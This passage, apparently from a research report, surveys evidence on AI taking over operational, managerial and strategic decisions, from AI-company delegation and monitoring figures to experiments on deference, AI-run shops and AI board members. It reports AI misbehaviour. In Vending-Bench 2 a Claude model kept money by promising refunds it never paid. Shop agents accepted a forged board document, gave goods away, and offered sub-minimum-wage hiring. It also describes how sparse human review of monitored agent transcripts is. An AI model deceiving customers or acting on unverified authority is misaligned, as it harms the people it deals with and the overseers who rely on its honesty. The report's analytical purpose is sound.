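Anthropic could infer the user's occupation in about 70% of sessions. Management was among the five largest occupational groups and one of the fastest growing outside software. In sessions that produced code, managers had the highest rate of success backed by clear evidence, slightly ahead of software engineers. Their experience of directing people may help them direct an agent, or they may be more likely to say when they are satisfied, which the study counted as evidence of success. These managers were using Claude to write software, which is mostly operational work, so the result is not evidence that Claude was making decisions about staff or budgets.

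Stanford researchers also found, in a report carried by the brokerage Webull, that people set the direction in nearly three quarters of the Claude conversations studied and typically adapted its answers instead of using them word for word. Users were especially likely to bring consequential work to Claude when they wanted professional guidance, above all on legal and financial questions. The study did not examine executives separately, but if they behave the same way, AI would first enter high-stakes decisions as an adviser.

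Both results probably overstate how much people direct AI in general. Anthropic's coding study left out non-interactive use, in which nobody exchanges messages with Claude as it works. Such use is a substantial share of activity, and would include a firm letting an agent pay invoices overnight. The logs that best show how people and AI divide decisions therefore exclude many of the cases where AI is most likely to have authority.

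Another Anthropic study covered millions of interactions, including those of agents that other companies had built on Claude. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of these agents' tool calls, the steps in which an agent uses other software. A tool call could pay a supplier or look up an address, so the count shows where agents are active but not how much authority they have.

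### Execution inside AI companies

A company that studies its own staff knows who they are and can find out what happened to their work. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, conducted 53 interviews and analyzed its internal Claude Code logs. AI companies have since published more figures on how much of their research and development they delegate to AI.

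Several of these figures appear together in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. The report divides the delegation of AI research into execution, review and decision-making. Execution, such as writing code and preparing training data, is mostly operational. Decision-making ranges from choosing the next experiment to strategic decisions such as setting the direction of research and approving a model's release. Review can happen at any level.

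Organizations have delegated more to AI in execution than at any other level. As of November 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company at any one time. OpenAI's research organization used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor.

These figures measure volume, and agents can produce a lot of work that nobody needs. They also don't show who chose what the code was for. Quality seems to have kept up, at least by Anthropic's own account. According to The Decoder, the company judged Claude's code somewhat worse than its employees' code in late 2025 and roughly equal to it in 2026.

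### Review inside AI companies

In safety monitoring at Anthropic, AI systems read through what agents have done and flag anything that may be harmful. They flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Other AI systems filter and summarize these, and people read about 50, or one in 2,000.

The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People doing this kind of review therefore read about one in every one to two million. These numbers cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Pistillo and colleagues infer that between 0.001% and 0.01% of agents' coding sessions at OpenAI went to a person for review.

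The summary of the Apollo report says that people review less than 0.01% of agents' activity. This claim is too broad, because the monitoring figures leave out review by engineers who give an agent a task and read the resulting code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more, so people there were evidently still reviewing code. A footnote in the Apollo report acknowledges that the public data on review are mainly about monitoring.

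AI can also check code for mistakes. According to The Decoder, Anthropic analyzed past bugs that had caused incidents on claude.ai and found that automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of them before release. All of these bugs had got past the company's checks at the time, but Claude would still have missed about two thirds of them, so the result supports using AI review in addition to human reviewers rather than in place of them.

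Safety staff usually review transcripts after an agent has acted rather than approve its actions in advance. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitoring system flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Some monitors can block individual actions before they happen. Otherwise, agents make many operational decisions under delegated authority, and people can only correct the results later.

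How well the human reviewers perform is unknown. Apollo has tested some of the automated monitors by planting problems in records of agents' work and counting how many the monitors missed. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for the human reviewers who come after the monitors. American airport security routinely runs such tests by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto its officers' X-ray screens.

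### Decisions inside AI companies

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* provides the main figure on decision-making. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

"Leads" is the second-highest level on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At this level, agents complete most of a task from start to finish after a high-level request, while people supervise, correct course and approve the results. One level down, at "AI collaborates", agents do large parts of the work under close direction, and people still make the decisions and fit the parts together. More than 90% of the work was at one of these levels or higher, and Claude was not fully autonomous in any type of work Anthropic measured. Claude therefore collaborated on at least 64% of the work, well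 over twice the share it led.

By this definition, a person still approves the work that AI leads, so the figure could reach 100% with people still approving every release. The rise to 26% shows that people have stopped making many of the detailed decisions, which is a large change for six months.

The Apollo report interprets the figure in two incompatible ways. Its summary says the growth of AI-led work means that companies are increasingly handing over high-level decisions, including safety assessments and model deployment. The body calls decision-making the least advanced of the three components and says that people still set the higher-level directions, and that chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees still control the most consequential approvals.

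The company figures cited in this report support its body. None shows an AI system with permission to approve a release or a safety assessment, and the definition of "leads" leaves approval to people. The companies may change this. Anthropic is considering a rule that would require human approval for certain decisions, but has not said which ones.

The change so far has been greatest just below that level, in choosing and designing experiments. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful human role was setting the direction. Anthropic has also compared AI and human choices of the next step in research sessions, and gentic.news reports that the best model's choice beat the human one 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. These figures measure the quality of the AI's suggestions, not how often researchers followed them or whether an agent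 could have gone ahead without asking.

The share of work that AI does is a poor guide to who controls decisions at the top. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, as excerpted on the link blog skybrian-links, describes setting direction as a single-digit percentage of the work. AI could therefore do more than 90% of the work while people chose every direction, and if it then took over those choices too, its share would rise by less than ten percentage points.

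An independent assessment also suggests that AI was mostly working under researchers' direction. From August to October 2026, the evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Globaia's summary, the speedup came mainly from AI that helped researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers saw "signs of life". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the basis for the conclusions.

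The approval figures describe formal authority, but more of the real authority may have shifted to AI. AI agents generate much of the data used to test new models, and they filter, summarize and analyze the results. A safety committee that reads an AI's summary of tests run by other AIs may have little independent basis for refusing a release. In that case, the Apollo report's summary would be closer to the truth than the published figures can show. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies test this by mixing deliberately flawed proposals with real ones and reporting how many the approvers reject.

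The published figures also leave out most managerial decisions. The report proposes that companies disclose how much computing power their agents can allocate to experiments at their own discretion. Computing power is one of the scarcest resources at an AI company, so this would come close to measuring whether AI sets budgets. The report's figures don't include that number, or cover who hires researchers or assigns them to projects. They also don't show how early the companies' executives began asking AI about strategy, so they can't be used to test the advice-first order.

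### How far AI companies resemble other firms

Delegating to AI is easier for AI companies than for most firms. Their main product is software, the field where agents are most active, and their staff know the models unusually well and can build systems to monitor them. An appliance maker that buys an agent from a supplier has neither advantage, and much of its work involves warehouses, repair technicians and customers.

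Waiting for a person also hurts an AI company more than it hurts the appliance firm. Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle until somebody responds. For a company racing competitors, every human check adds a harmful delay as well as the reviewer's wages. The appliance firm has 30 days to pay a typical invoice, so it loses nothing if the clerk takes until tomorrow. At the same error rate, an AI company therefore has reason to drop a review sooner.

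Other firms may learn more from what kind of work AI companies delegated first than from how quickly they did it. Writing research code is operational work, but it is highly paid, and much of it is unstructured in Gorry and Morton's sense because there is no fixed procedure for writing a new program. However, programmers can often test the result within minutes and undo a bad change. If AI companies delegated coding first for that reason, a bank's software department might follow them quickly, while its routine payments, which are simpler but harder to reverse, could stay under human approval for longer.

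The evidence comes mostly from the companies themselves, which choose what to measure and when to publish it. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, describes the public evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases. An AI company may want to report a high figure to impress investors with how much its model does, or to persuade governments that the technology needs attention. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organizations work inside the company and monitor the measures it has published, including the share of research that AI performs.

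## Experiments with AI as adviser and as manager

Usage logs and company reports rarely show whether the person approving an AI's work would notice a mistake in it. Experimenters can test this by planting mistakes. They can also ask people which decisions they would hand over, or put an AI in charge of a small business and measure its profit or loss. Most of these experiments used tasks very different from board-level decisions, and several used models that are now well behind the best.

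### How often people follow a wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Wharton School researchers Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people short puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In the classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the obvious wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation.

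In the first experiment, 359 people worked on seven puzzles each in a laboratory. About two thirds of them could consult the chatbot, and did so on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out. It resembles rubber-stamping, except that these participants had everything they needed to find the chatbot's mistakes.

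The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, so some participants would have written them without any help. The share of puzzles that people got right is a better guide:

| Experiment | Without AI | AI gave the right answer | AI gave the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% |
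| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

In the first experiment, a wrong answer from the chatbot lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points and a right one raised it by 25. A chatbot that was wrong half the time still raised the average score from 46% to 51%. On these figures, it only had to be right more than 36% of the time to do more good than harm, so people who would have failed most of the puzzles alone had reason to rely on it.

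In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20% in the group without rewards or feedback, but they still followed more than half. When the chatbot was wrong, they scored 19 points lower than they did without AI. Because they were better at the puzzles, the chatbot would have had to be right more often to help them, about 53% of the time.

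In the second experiment, time pressure did not make people noticeably more deferential to the chatbot. Participants with only 30 seconds per puzzle followed 72% of its wrong answers, against 75% for those with unlimited time. Hurrying made people worse at the puzzles, but it may not have increased deference because most of them already deferred. A manager with two hundred recommendations to clear may therefore not be much easier to mislead than one with twenty, at least if neither was checking them anyway.

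In the first experiment, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for people without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, which persisted when the advice was wrong and participants had a financial reason to be accurate. Executives who admit they don't know something will usually ask someone else, so if AI advice makes them less willing to admit it, a firm could lose a second opinion as well as a correct answer.

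Puzzles like these don't correspond to any level of organizational decision. Each has one right answer and takes a minute or two, and a wrong answer harms nobody. The participants had no expertise to draw on, unlike a clerk who has processed a supplier's invoices for ten years, and no colleagues to ask. The experiments show that people can defer heavily to a fluent wrong answer, but can't show how often managers do.

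*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the AI adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The fifth conversation measured how much participants still trusted the adviser.

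When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an adviser with a perfect record persuaded them 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21%. Without that feedback, the good adviser persuaded them 38% of the time and the bad one 48%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two advisers as equally persuasive. Trust was high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. In a separate comparison that included feedback, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human ones 65%.

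Organizations find out much sooner whether routine work was done well than whether a strategic decision was right. If the appliance firm's software fails to pay an invoice, the supplier calls within weeks. If a chatbot recommends buying the wrong competitor, the firm may need five years to find out, and it will never learn how the companies it passed over would have done. If executives behave like these participants, an AI with poor judgment would soon lose its standing in the accounts department but could keep it for years in the boardroom. AI advisers would then have lasting real authority over strategy without good results to justify it. However, this extrapolates a long way from five short conversations about questions that have a right answer.

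### Advice on forecasts and real businesses

In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (2025), Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders showed nearly 300 managers and executives the recent share price of the chipmaker Nvidia and asked them to predict the price a month later. Half could then question ChatGPT, while the other half discussed the forecast with one another. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and confident, and their forecasts got worse, while the discussion groups became more cautious and accurate.

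All of the forecasts concerned Nvidia, so the result depends heavily on how its shares happened to move, and a sharp rise would have made the optimistic forecasts more accurate. Still, there is independent evidence that the optimism was not an accident. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models forecasting share prices extrapolate recent trends too strongly, although individual shares tend to reverse. The models' forecasts were also too optimistic on average, and their ranges were too narrow.

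A price forecast can feed into a strategic decision, such as whether to pay for an acquisition in shares, but nobody in the experiment had to make such a decision. The experiment does compare two sources of advice that executives have, chatbots and colleagues. Capgemini's survey found that executives use AI far less in group meetings than on their own. If time with a chatbot replaces a conversation with colleagues, a firm could lose the caution that made the discussion groups better forecasters. No participants did both, so the experiment can't show whether a discussion afterward would have corrected the chatbot's optimistic advice.

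*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. The researchers set up GPT-4 to act as a Kenyan business adviser and gave a random half of the owners access to it through WhatsApp. They then tracked revenues and profits, and detected no average effect on either.

Otis and colleagues found that the average combined opposite effects. Owners whose businesses had been doing well gained just over 15% from the adviser, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, and the difference came from which suggestions they picked and how they carried them out. For example, the suggestions for a struggling shop might include cutting prices, which can ruin a business that barely covers its costs. An owner has to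 know her margins to recognize that this is bad advice for her shop.

The owner of a small shop makes operational, managerial and strategic decisions herself, so the trial can't separate the three levels. It also doesn't cover large firms, where one person asks for advice, another approves it and a third carries it out. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model would probably produce a better list, but as long as people choose from it, the results will depend on their judgment. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, these owners kept real authority, and some would have been better off without the advice.

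Newer work tests AI built for strategy rather than general chatbots. *Beyond Black Boxes* describes Aristotle, a system of several AI agents that helps people develop and question a theory of how their business will succeed. The study compares the reasoning, beliefs and plans of strategists who use Aristotle with those of strategists who have general AI assistance or none. Researchers can observe these outcomes within weeks. The study doesn't measure profits, so even a clear advantage for Aristotle wouldn't show whether firms that used it chose better strategies.

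### Managers reviewing AI drafts

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary paper by researchers at Boston University and the consulting firm BCG, describes an experiment with 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Each was given five documents to review and sign off, all with planted errors. Finance managers got budget documents, and human resources managers got job descriptions. Some managers were told that an AI tool they had used wrote the drafts, others that an "AI employee" did, and others that a human employee did, but the drafts were the same in all three cases.

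The label made no significant difference across the whole sample, but it did among the 23% of managers whose organizations list AI agents on their organizational or workflow charts. In this group, managers who thought an AI employee had written the drafts caught 7 percentage points fewer errors than those who thought an AI tool had, a relative drop of 16%. They also assigned themselves about 9 points less of the responsibility and were 22 points more likely to ask for additional review.

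These figures imply that even the more careful group caught only about 44% of the errors, close to the two fifths assumed in the invented example of reviewing a department's budget. This suggests that a signature on an AI-drafted budget gives only limited protection against mistakes.

The 23% is about 290 people divided among three labels, so the effect could be smaller in a larger study. Firms that list AI agents on their charts are also bigger, more often in technology or finance, and more enthusiastic about AI. The experiment shows that the label matters to managers at such firms, but not that putting AI on the chart made them susceptible to the label.

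Asking for another review could be sensible if the next person reads carefully, but that person may catch few additional errors if they assume the first manager has already checked the draft. The study didn't follow the documents to that second review. It also tested only whether managers notice errors in a document. Noticing that an error-free budget gives money to the wrong department is harder, and it matters more for managerial decisions.

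### Which decisions people would hand over

If the bottom-up order is right, people should be more willing to let AI make operational decisions than strategic ones. The experimental evidence on this is limited. None of the studies described here asks the same managers about operational, managerial and strategic decisions with similar stakes and then carries out their choices. Most vary something else, such as the subject or the amount of control given to the AI, and measure what people say they would do.

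Haesevoets, De Cremer and colleagues (2021), in *Human-machine collaboration in managerial decision making*, asked managers how much say a machine should have. The managers accepted some role for machines but wanted people to have the larger share, and acceptance peaked when human judgment counted for about 70% and the machine's for about 30%. In a yes-or-no decision, the 30% amounts to advice because it can never outvote the 70%, but it can settle every close case when the decision involves adding up scores for ten job candidates. The research covers managerial decisions as a group, does not compare them with decisions at higher or lower levels of the organization, and predates ChatGPT.

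The more recent *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) varied whether the AI gave advice or acted for the user. It presented 121 people in the United States and the United Kingdom with everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Three AI advisers responded to each dilemma. Participants then said which adviser, if any, they would use for new tasks. They chose none of the advisers 12% of the time when the task was only to consult one, and 38% of the time when the adviser would act on their behalf.

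People thus distinguish advice from authority even when the subject is similar, as the bottom-up order assumes. But they still picked an adviser that would act in 62% of the choices. Those tasks were hypothetical and personal, and willingness to let an AI decline an imaginary dinner invitation does not show that people would let it set a repair department's budget. The low rate of refusal for consultation also fits the advice-first order, since few people minded hearing an AI's opinion even on weighty matters.

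The subject of the decision also matters. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults about 45 tasks in nine areas of life between April and July 2026 (*What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, 2026). The respondents wanted AI to do more in travel and communication, and less in health and professional work. When describing how the AI should work, they asked for help or collaboration in 66% of their answers and for the AI to carry out the task itself in 48%. Some answers included both. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people want AI to do much of the work while they keep control. But respondents explicitly asked to keep approval or the final say in only 9% of answers, so many either took that for granted or didn't care about it.

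Wheeler and colleagues also summarize an audit by Shao and colleagues of 844 tasks in 104 American occupations. Workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI agents, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human control than experts considered technically necessary. This suggests that whether a task is handed to AI depends only partly on whether AI can do it.

Founders of young companies can act on such preferences more easily than most workers. A June 2026 working paper by Colaiacovo and Koning, summarized in Buteau's *AI delegation is a management choice not a capability test*, studied 199 of these founders and found that whether they adopted AI depended as much on their willingness to delegate as on how capable they thought the models were. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people who expected an AI to be right were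 much more likely to hand it a decision. But after seeing how it performed, they changed their expectations only about half as much as the evidence warranted. A firm's delegation could therefore lag well behind improvements in the models, and a firm that had trusted a system too much would also be slow to correct itself.

Leaders may keep some tasks because of what staff expect from them. Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues (2027) found that leaders were more reluctant to let an AI assistant communicate with employees about sensitive issues than about operational ones. A consistent reason across their studies was that leaders felt their role required them to show care. For example, a manager might let AI announce a change in the shift schedule but insist on announcing layoffs herself, even if the AI wrote better announcements. Both messages are part of a manager's job, so the finding is about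 differences between tasks within the managerial level. It also concerns who delivers a decision, not necessarily who makes it.

Other experiments have found people less willing to delegate a strategic decision to AI than to another person, but more willing to delegate a morally difficult one to AI. They could be delegating morally difficult decisions to avoid blame. If so, managers might be quickest to hand over decisions they find unpleasant, such as choosing whom to dismiss, whatever level those decisions are at.

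A direct test of the two orders would use pairs of decisions like those in Gorry and Morton's grid. Researchers could ask managers whether they would let AI choose a factory's location, which is strategic but structured, and whether they would let it schedule jobs in a workshop, which is operational but was unstructured in 1971. They could make the possible loss the same for both decisions and have the managers bear the outcome, in a simulated firm if not a real one. If managers still kept the factory decision for themselves, rank itself would matter to them.

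### AI in charge of a shop

A few companies have given an AI a manager's job. In 2025, for *Project Vend*, Anthropic and the AI testing company Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payments. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had to choose the stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy.

The AI shopkeeper Claudius lost money over about a month. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and granted discounts to people who argued for them. Anthropic nevertheless thought that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon", because better tools and a less accommodating model could fix most of the failures. But stocking a refrigerator and pricing its contents are operational decisions. Claudius had no staff to supervise or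 budgets to divide, so the first phase could provide little evidence about middle management.

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claudius ran on newer models and had better tools, including customer records and a web browser. Anthropic also put it under an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, which set targets and approved plans. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved, according to The Decoder.

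The supervisor was less strict than those figures suggest. When Claudius asked to treat a customer leniently, Seymour Cash approved about eight requests for every one it refused. The shop did improve and expanded to New York and London, and Anthropic found that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. But Anthropic credited procedures, such as making Claudius check prices before quoting them, more than pressure from the AI boss. Models, tools and management changed at overlapping times, so nobody can say how much the supervisor contributed. Both agents were versions of Claude, and a supervisor that shares its subordinate's tendency to please is a weak check on it.

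Several of the strangest failures concerned authority. Claudius mistook a vote on what to call the chief executive for an election to the post, and a staff member called Mihir nearly got the job before people intervened. According to Anthropic, when an employee reported a shoplifter, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* then tested the system in their newsroom. According to a passage from the newspaper quoted on Hacker News, they gave the agents a fake document in which the board suspended Seymour Cash's power to approve decisions and stopped all for-profit sales. The two agents discussed it, the AI chief executive accepted it, and everything in the machine became free. A human executive would probably have called a director to check. An AI with real spending power needs a reliable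 way to establish who is entitled to give it orders, and running a vending machine at a profit doesn't show that it has one.

Many of Claudius's customers were trying to trick it for fun, which made its task harder than an ordinary shopkeeper's. Its task was also much easier in other ways, because the sums were tiny and people stood ready to step in. Project Vend can reveal kinds of failure, but it can't show how often they would occur at a company with auditors, contracts and ordinary customers.

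Simulations allow cleaner comparisons between models. In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs gives each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine business to run for a year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, compared with about $5,500 for the previous leader, Gemini 3 Pro. It kept some of that money by promising customers refunds and not paying them. The early agents failed mainly because they were gullible. Opus 4.6 made a good profit partly through dishonesty, which an owner who looked only at profit would have missed. The test again covers almost entirely operational decisions, and it leaves out the risk that cheated customers would take legal action.

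In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco managed by an agent named Luna that runs on Claude models. According to *World's first AI store manager*, a September 2026 podcast episode, Luna had $100,000 to spend, negotiated with suppliers and hired human staff. Hiring and supervising people are managerial decisions, so Andon Market goes further than Project Vend.

In August, news outlets reported that Luna had fired an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten its own written policy and someone had to remind it. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that Luna issued repeated warnings and then recommended dismissal, and that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. The dismissal was therefore AI advice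 that people approved, despite the headlines. Luna also needed prompting because it had difficulty acting on a problem that nobody had raised with it. Klahr and Leavitt saw much the same weakness in the programs of 1967.

Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays the account of a visitor who found the shop without customers in September and losing money fast. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market Andon Labs. If that is right, a loss may not bother its owners much, and they have more reason than an ordinary retailer to leave an AI in charge.

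The company's café in Stockholm had a better start. Andon Labs signed the lease itself, then gave an agent called Mona a budget and full authority over operations. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covers the café's first two weeks, when curiosity about an AI-run café could have brought in much of the trade. Neither business has a comparable human-run business to measure it against, so neither shows whether a person would have done better. In Stockholm, people also made the largest strategic decision, to open a café, before the AI took over.

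### AI in charge of strategy

Andon Labs now also lets AI make the strategic decision of which business to enter. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, each model comes up with a business and starts it for real, and the one that earns the most wins. The models act on their decisions instead of recommending them to someone.

The results so far are poor. Eight of the businesses shown on the project's page, including a same-day printer of funeral programs and a translation service, had together made 11 sales and lost $1,142, of which the funeral business lost $503. Most new businesses started by people also lose money at first, and the project has no human entrants for comparison. The losses are also small enough that an investor could let an AI try a thousand ideas and keep the few that worked, which a large firm can't do when choosing acquisitions.

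*AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs* describes a 2024 simulation in which Hamza Mudassir and colleagues at the University of Cambridge had GPT-4o and 344 people play the chief executive of a car company. The simulation was a computer game based on the American market, and the human players were students and senior bank executives. Players made decisions about products, prices and other parts of the business, and a simulated board could fire them.

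GPT-4o did better than the human players on most measures, but the board fired it sooner. It coped badly with sudden shocks, such as the collapse in demand during the Covid-19 pandemic, because its decisions were fitted too closely to normal conditions. A more cautious chief executive might earn less in good years but be more likely to keep the job after a bad one.

The model in that game, GPT-4o, is more than two years old, and current models would probably play it better. The game's designers had also already decided what the problem was and which numbers mattered, which Klahr and Leavitt thought was the hardest part of a top manager's job. GPT-4o did not have to notice that its customers were losing interest in cars, persuade a skeptical factory manager, or decide whether to believe a letter from the board.

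## AI on boards and in cabinets, and what the law permits

Several organizations have given an AI a named place among their most senior decision-makers. Most of these appointments carry less power than the headlines suggested, although they look like the clearest evidence that AI can enter an organization at the top.

| System | Organization | Formal position | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
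| Aiden Insight | International Holding Company, Abu Dhabi | Board observer, no vote | Upgraded in 2025, with no known change of role |
| Ain | MGX, Abu Dhabi | Board observer | Introduced in 2025, with no known change of role |
| Ada | General Atlantic, United States | Investment committee member, no vote | No vote, though the chief executive can imagine one within 10 years |
| National AI System | Government of the United Arab Emirates | Advisory member of the cabinet | Due to start in January 2026 |
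| SKAI | Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan | Board member with one vote | Still on the board in August 2026 |
| Diella | Government of Albania | Minister in name, with the prime minister responsible for it | Prime minister still promoting it in September 2026 |

None of these systems is publicly known to have put a strategic decision into effect without people approving it.

### Observers and advisers

General Atlantic invests in growing companies, and a committee of five people decides which ones. In January 2025 its chief executive, Bill Ford, said the firm had added an AI called Ada as a non-voting sixth member. According to Axios' *AI "might be the biggest" tech cycle of his career* (2025), Ada draws on 45 years of the firm's investment memos, financial models and deal results. Ford also said Ada had disagreed with the human members before. Because an investment firm makes such decisions regularly,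 Ada has far more past cases to learn from than an AI advising the appliance firm's board on its one acquisition.

A rival firm, Advent International, has been more specific about what its system does. *'Excited and terrified'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the "IC Robot", which Advent trained on 13 years of investment committee papers. It reads each new proposal and compares the assumptions with past results. For example, it might show that no company of this type has ever reached the forecast profit margin. It has no vote, but Advent's James Brocklebank called it extremely powerful in prompting discussion. He also said that "we're working for the AI", referring to the work of organizing data so that the AI can use it.

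Less is known about the two observers in Abu Dhabi. International Holding Company, an investment group, appointed Aiden Insight to its board in 2024. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, reports that Aiden follows the discussion as it happens, identifies themes and offers analysis and proposals. The news agency Fergana reports that a 2025 version had a live news feed and a tool for looking up the company's financial figures. These additions resemble the executive information systems of the 1980s. MGX, another investment company, introduced Ain in 2025 as an observer that speaks and draws on internal and external data to support investment decisions.

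These descriptions list features but include no example of a decision that came out differently. The companies also had a reason to publicize them, because an AI on the board of one company advertises the products of another. The Abu Dhabi technology company G42 developed Aiden, and Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan has chaired G42, International Holding Company and MGX.

In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National AI System would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. It would analyze decisions immediately and give technical advice, both to the cabinet and to the boards of federal bodies and government-owned companies. No cabinet decision is publicly known to have changed because of it, but cabinets deliberate in private, so outsiders might not find out if one had.

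### What an agreement rate can show

Ada agrees with General Atlantic's team 80–90% of the time, according to the Capgemini Research Institute, which cites Axios. This could mean that the team relies heavily on Ada. It could equally mean that Ada has learned the team's preferences from 45 years of records, and that the team would have made the same choices without it.

The rate may not even show that Ada predicts the team's decisions well, because investment committees turn down many proposals. If a committee rejects 85 out of 100, a program that rejects every proposal will match its decisions 85% of the time.

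Suppose two committees each consider 100 proposals and end up agreeing with their AI on 85. In the first, the members had reached the same view on those 85 before hearing from the AI, and it changed no decisions. In the second, the members initially agreed with the AI on only 60 and then adopted its view on another 25, so it changed a quarter of the committee's decisions.

If the rate compares Ada's output with the committee's final decision, Ada did not determine the outcome in the 10–20% of cases where the two differed. In the other cases, its influence could have been anything from none to decisive.

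A firm could narrow this down by having each member record a vote before seeing the AI's recommendation, then keeping those votes with the recommendation and the final decision. A better test would hide the recommendation until after the vote for a random half of proposals. If the AI had only learned the committee's habits, the committee would agree with it about as often when the recommendation was hidden. If the second committee ran this test, agreement would be about 60% with the recommendation hidden and 85% with it visible, and 100 proposals would usually be enough to detect a gap that large.

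This test would still miss the IC Robot's influence before the meeting. Once Advent's analysts know which profit margins it flags, they may lower their forecasts or drop a deal before the committee sees it. The firm would have to keep early drafts and a list of abandoned deals to detect this.

The record also wouldn't show whether the influence was good. To judge that, a firm needs to know how the deals it made and the deals it declined turned out. Brocklebank says the IC Robot has information on both. An AI that learns only from which deals a committee approved will tend to repeat the committee's mistakes. Learning from results too would give it some basis for disagreeing.

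### A vote in Kazakhstan

SKAI, an AI on the board of Samruk-Kazyna, is the strongest case of an AI holding formal power at the top of an organization. Samruk-Kazyna is Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund and owns the national railway and much of the country's energy industry. The government, its only shareholder, elected SKAI to the board in September 2025, and Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) presented it as an independent digital director with voting rights. The board makes strategic decisions. Ospanov lists share issues, large borrowing and the purchase of stakes of 10% or more in other companies.

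SKAI's known work is more modest. *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025) describes its first meeting. SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen 75% in a year, to 721 billion tenge, and forecast that a locomotive deal would take the fund well past its target. A staff member could have done this analysis with a spreadsheet. According to the government's account, the fund also signed 414 contracts with 516 producers in the earlier period. Many of the contracts would have to cover several producers each, so one of the numbers is probably wrong, though the mistake may be the press office's rather than SKAI's.

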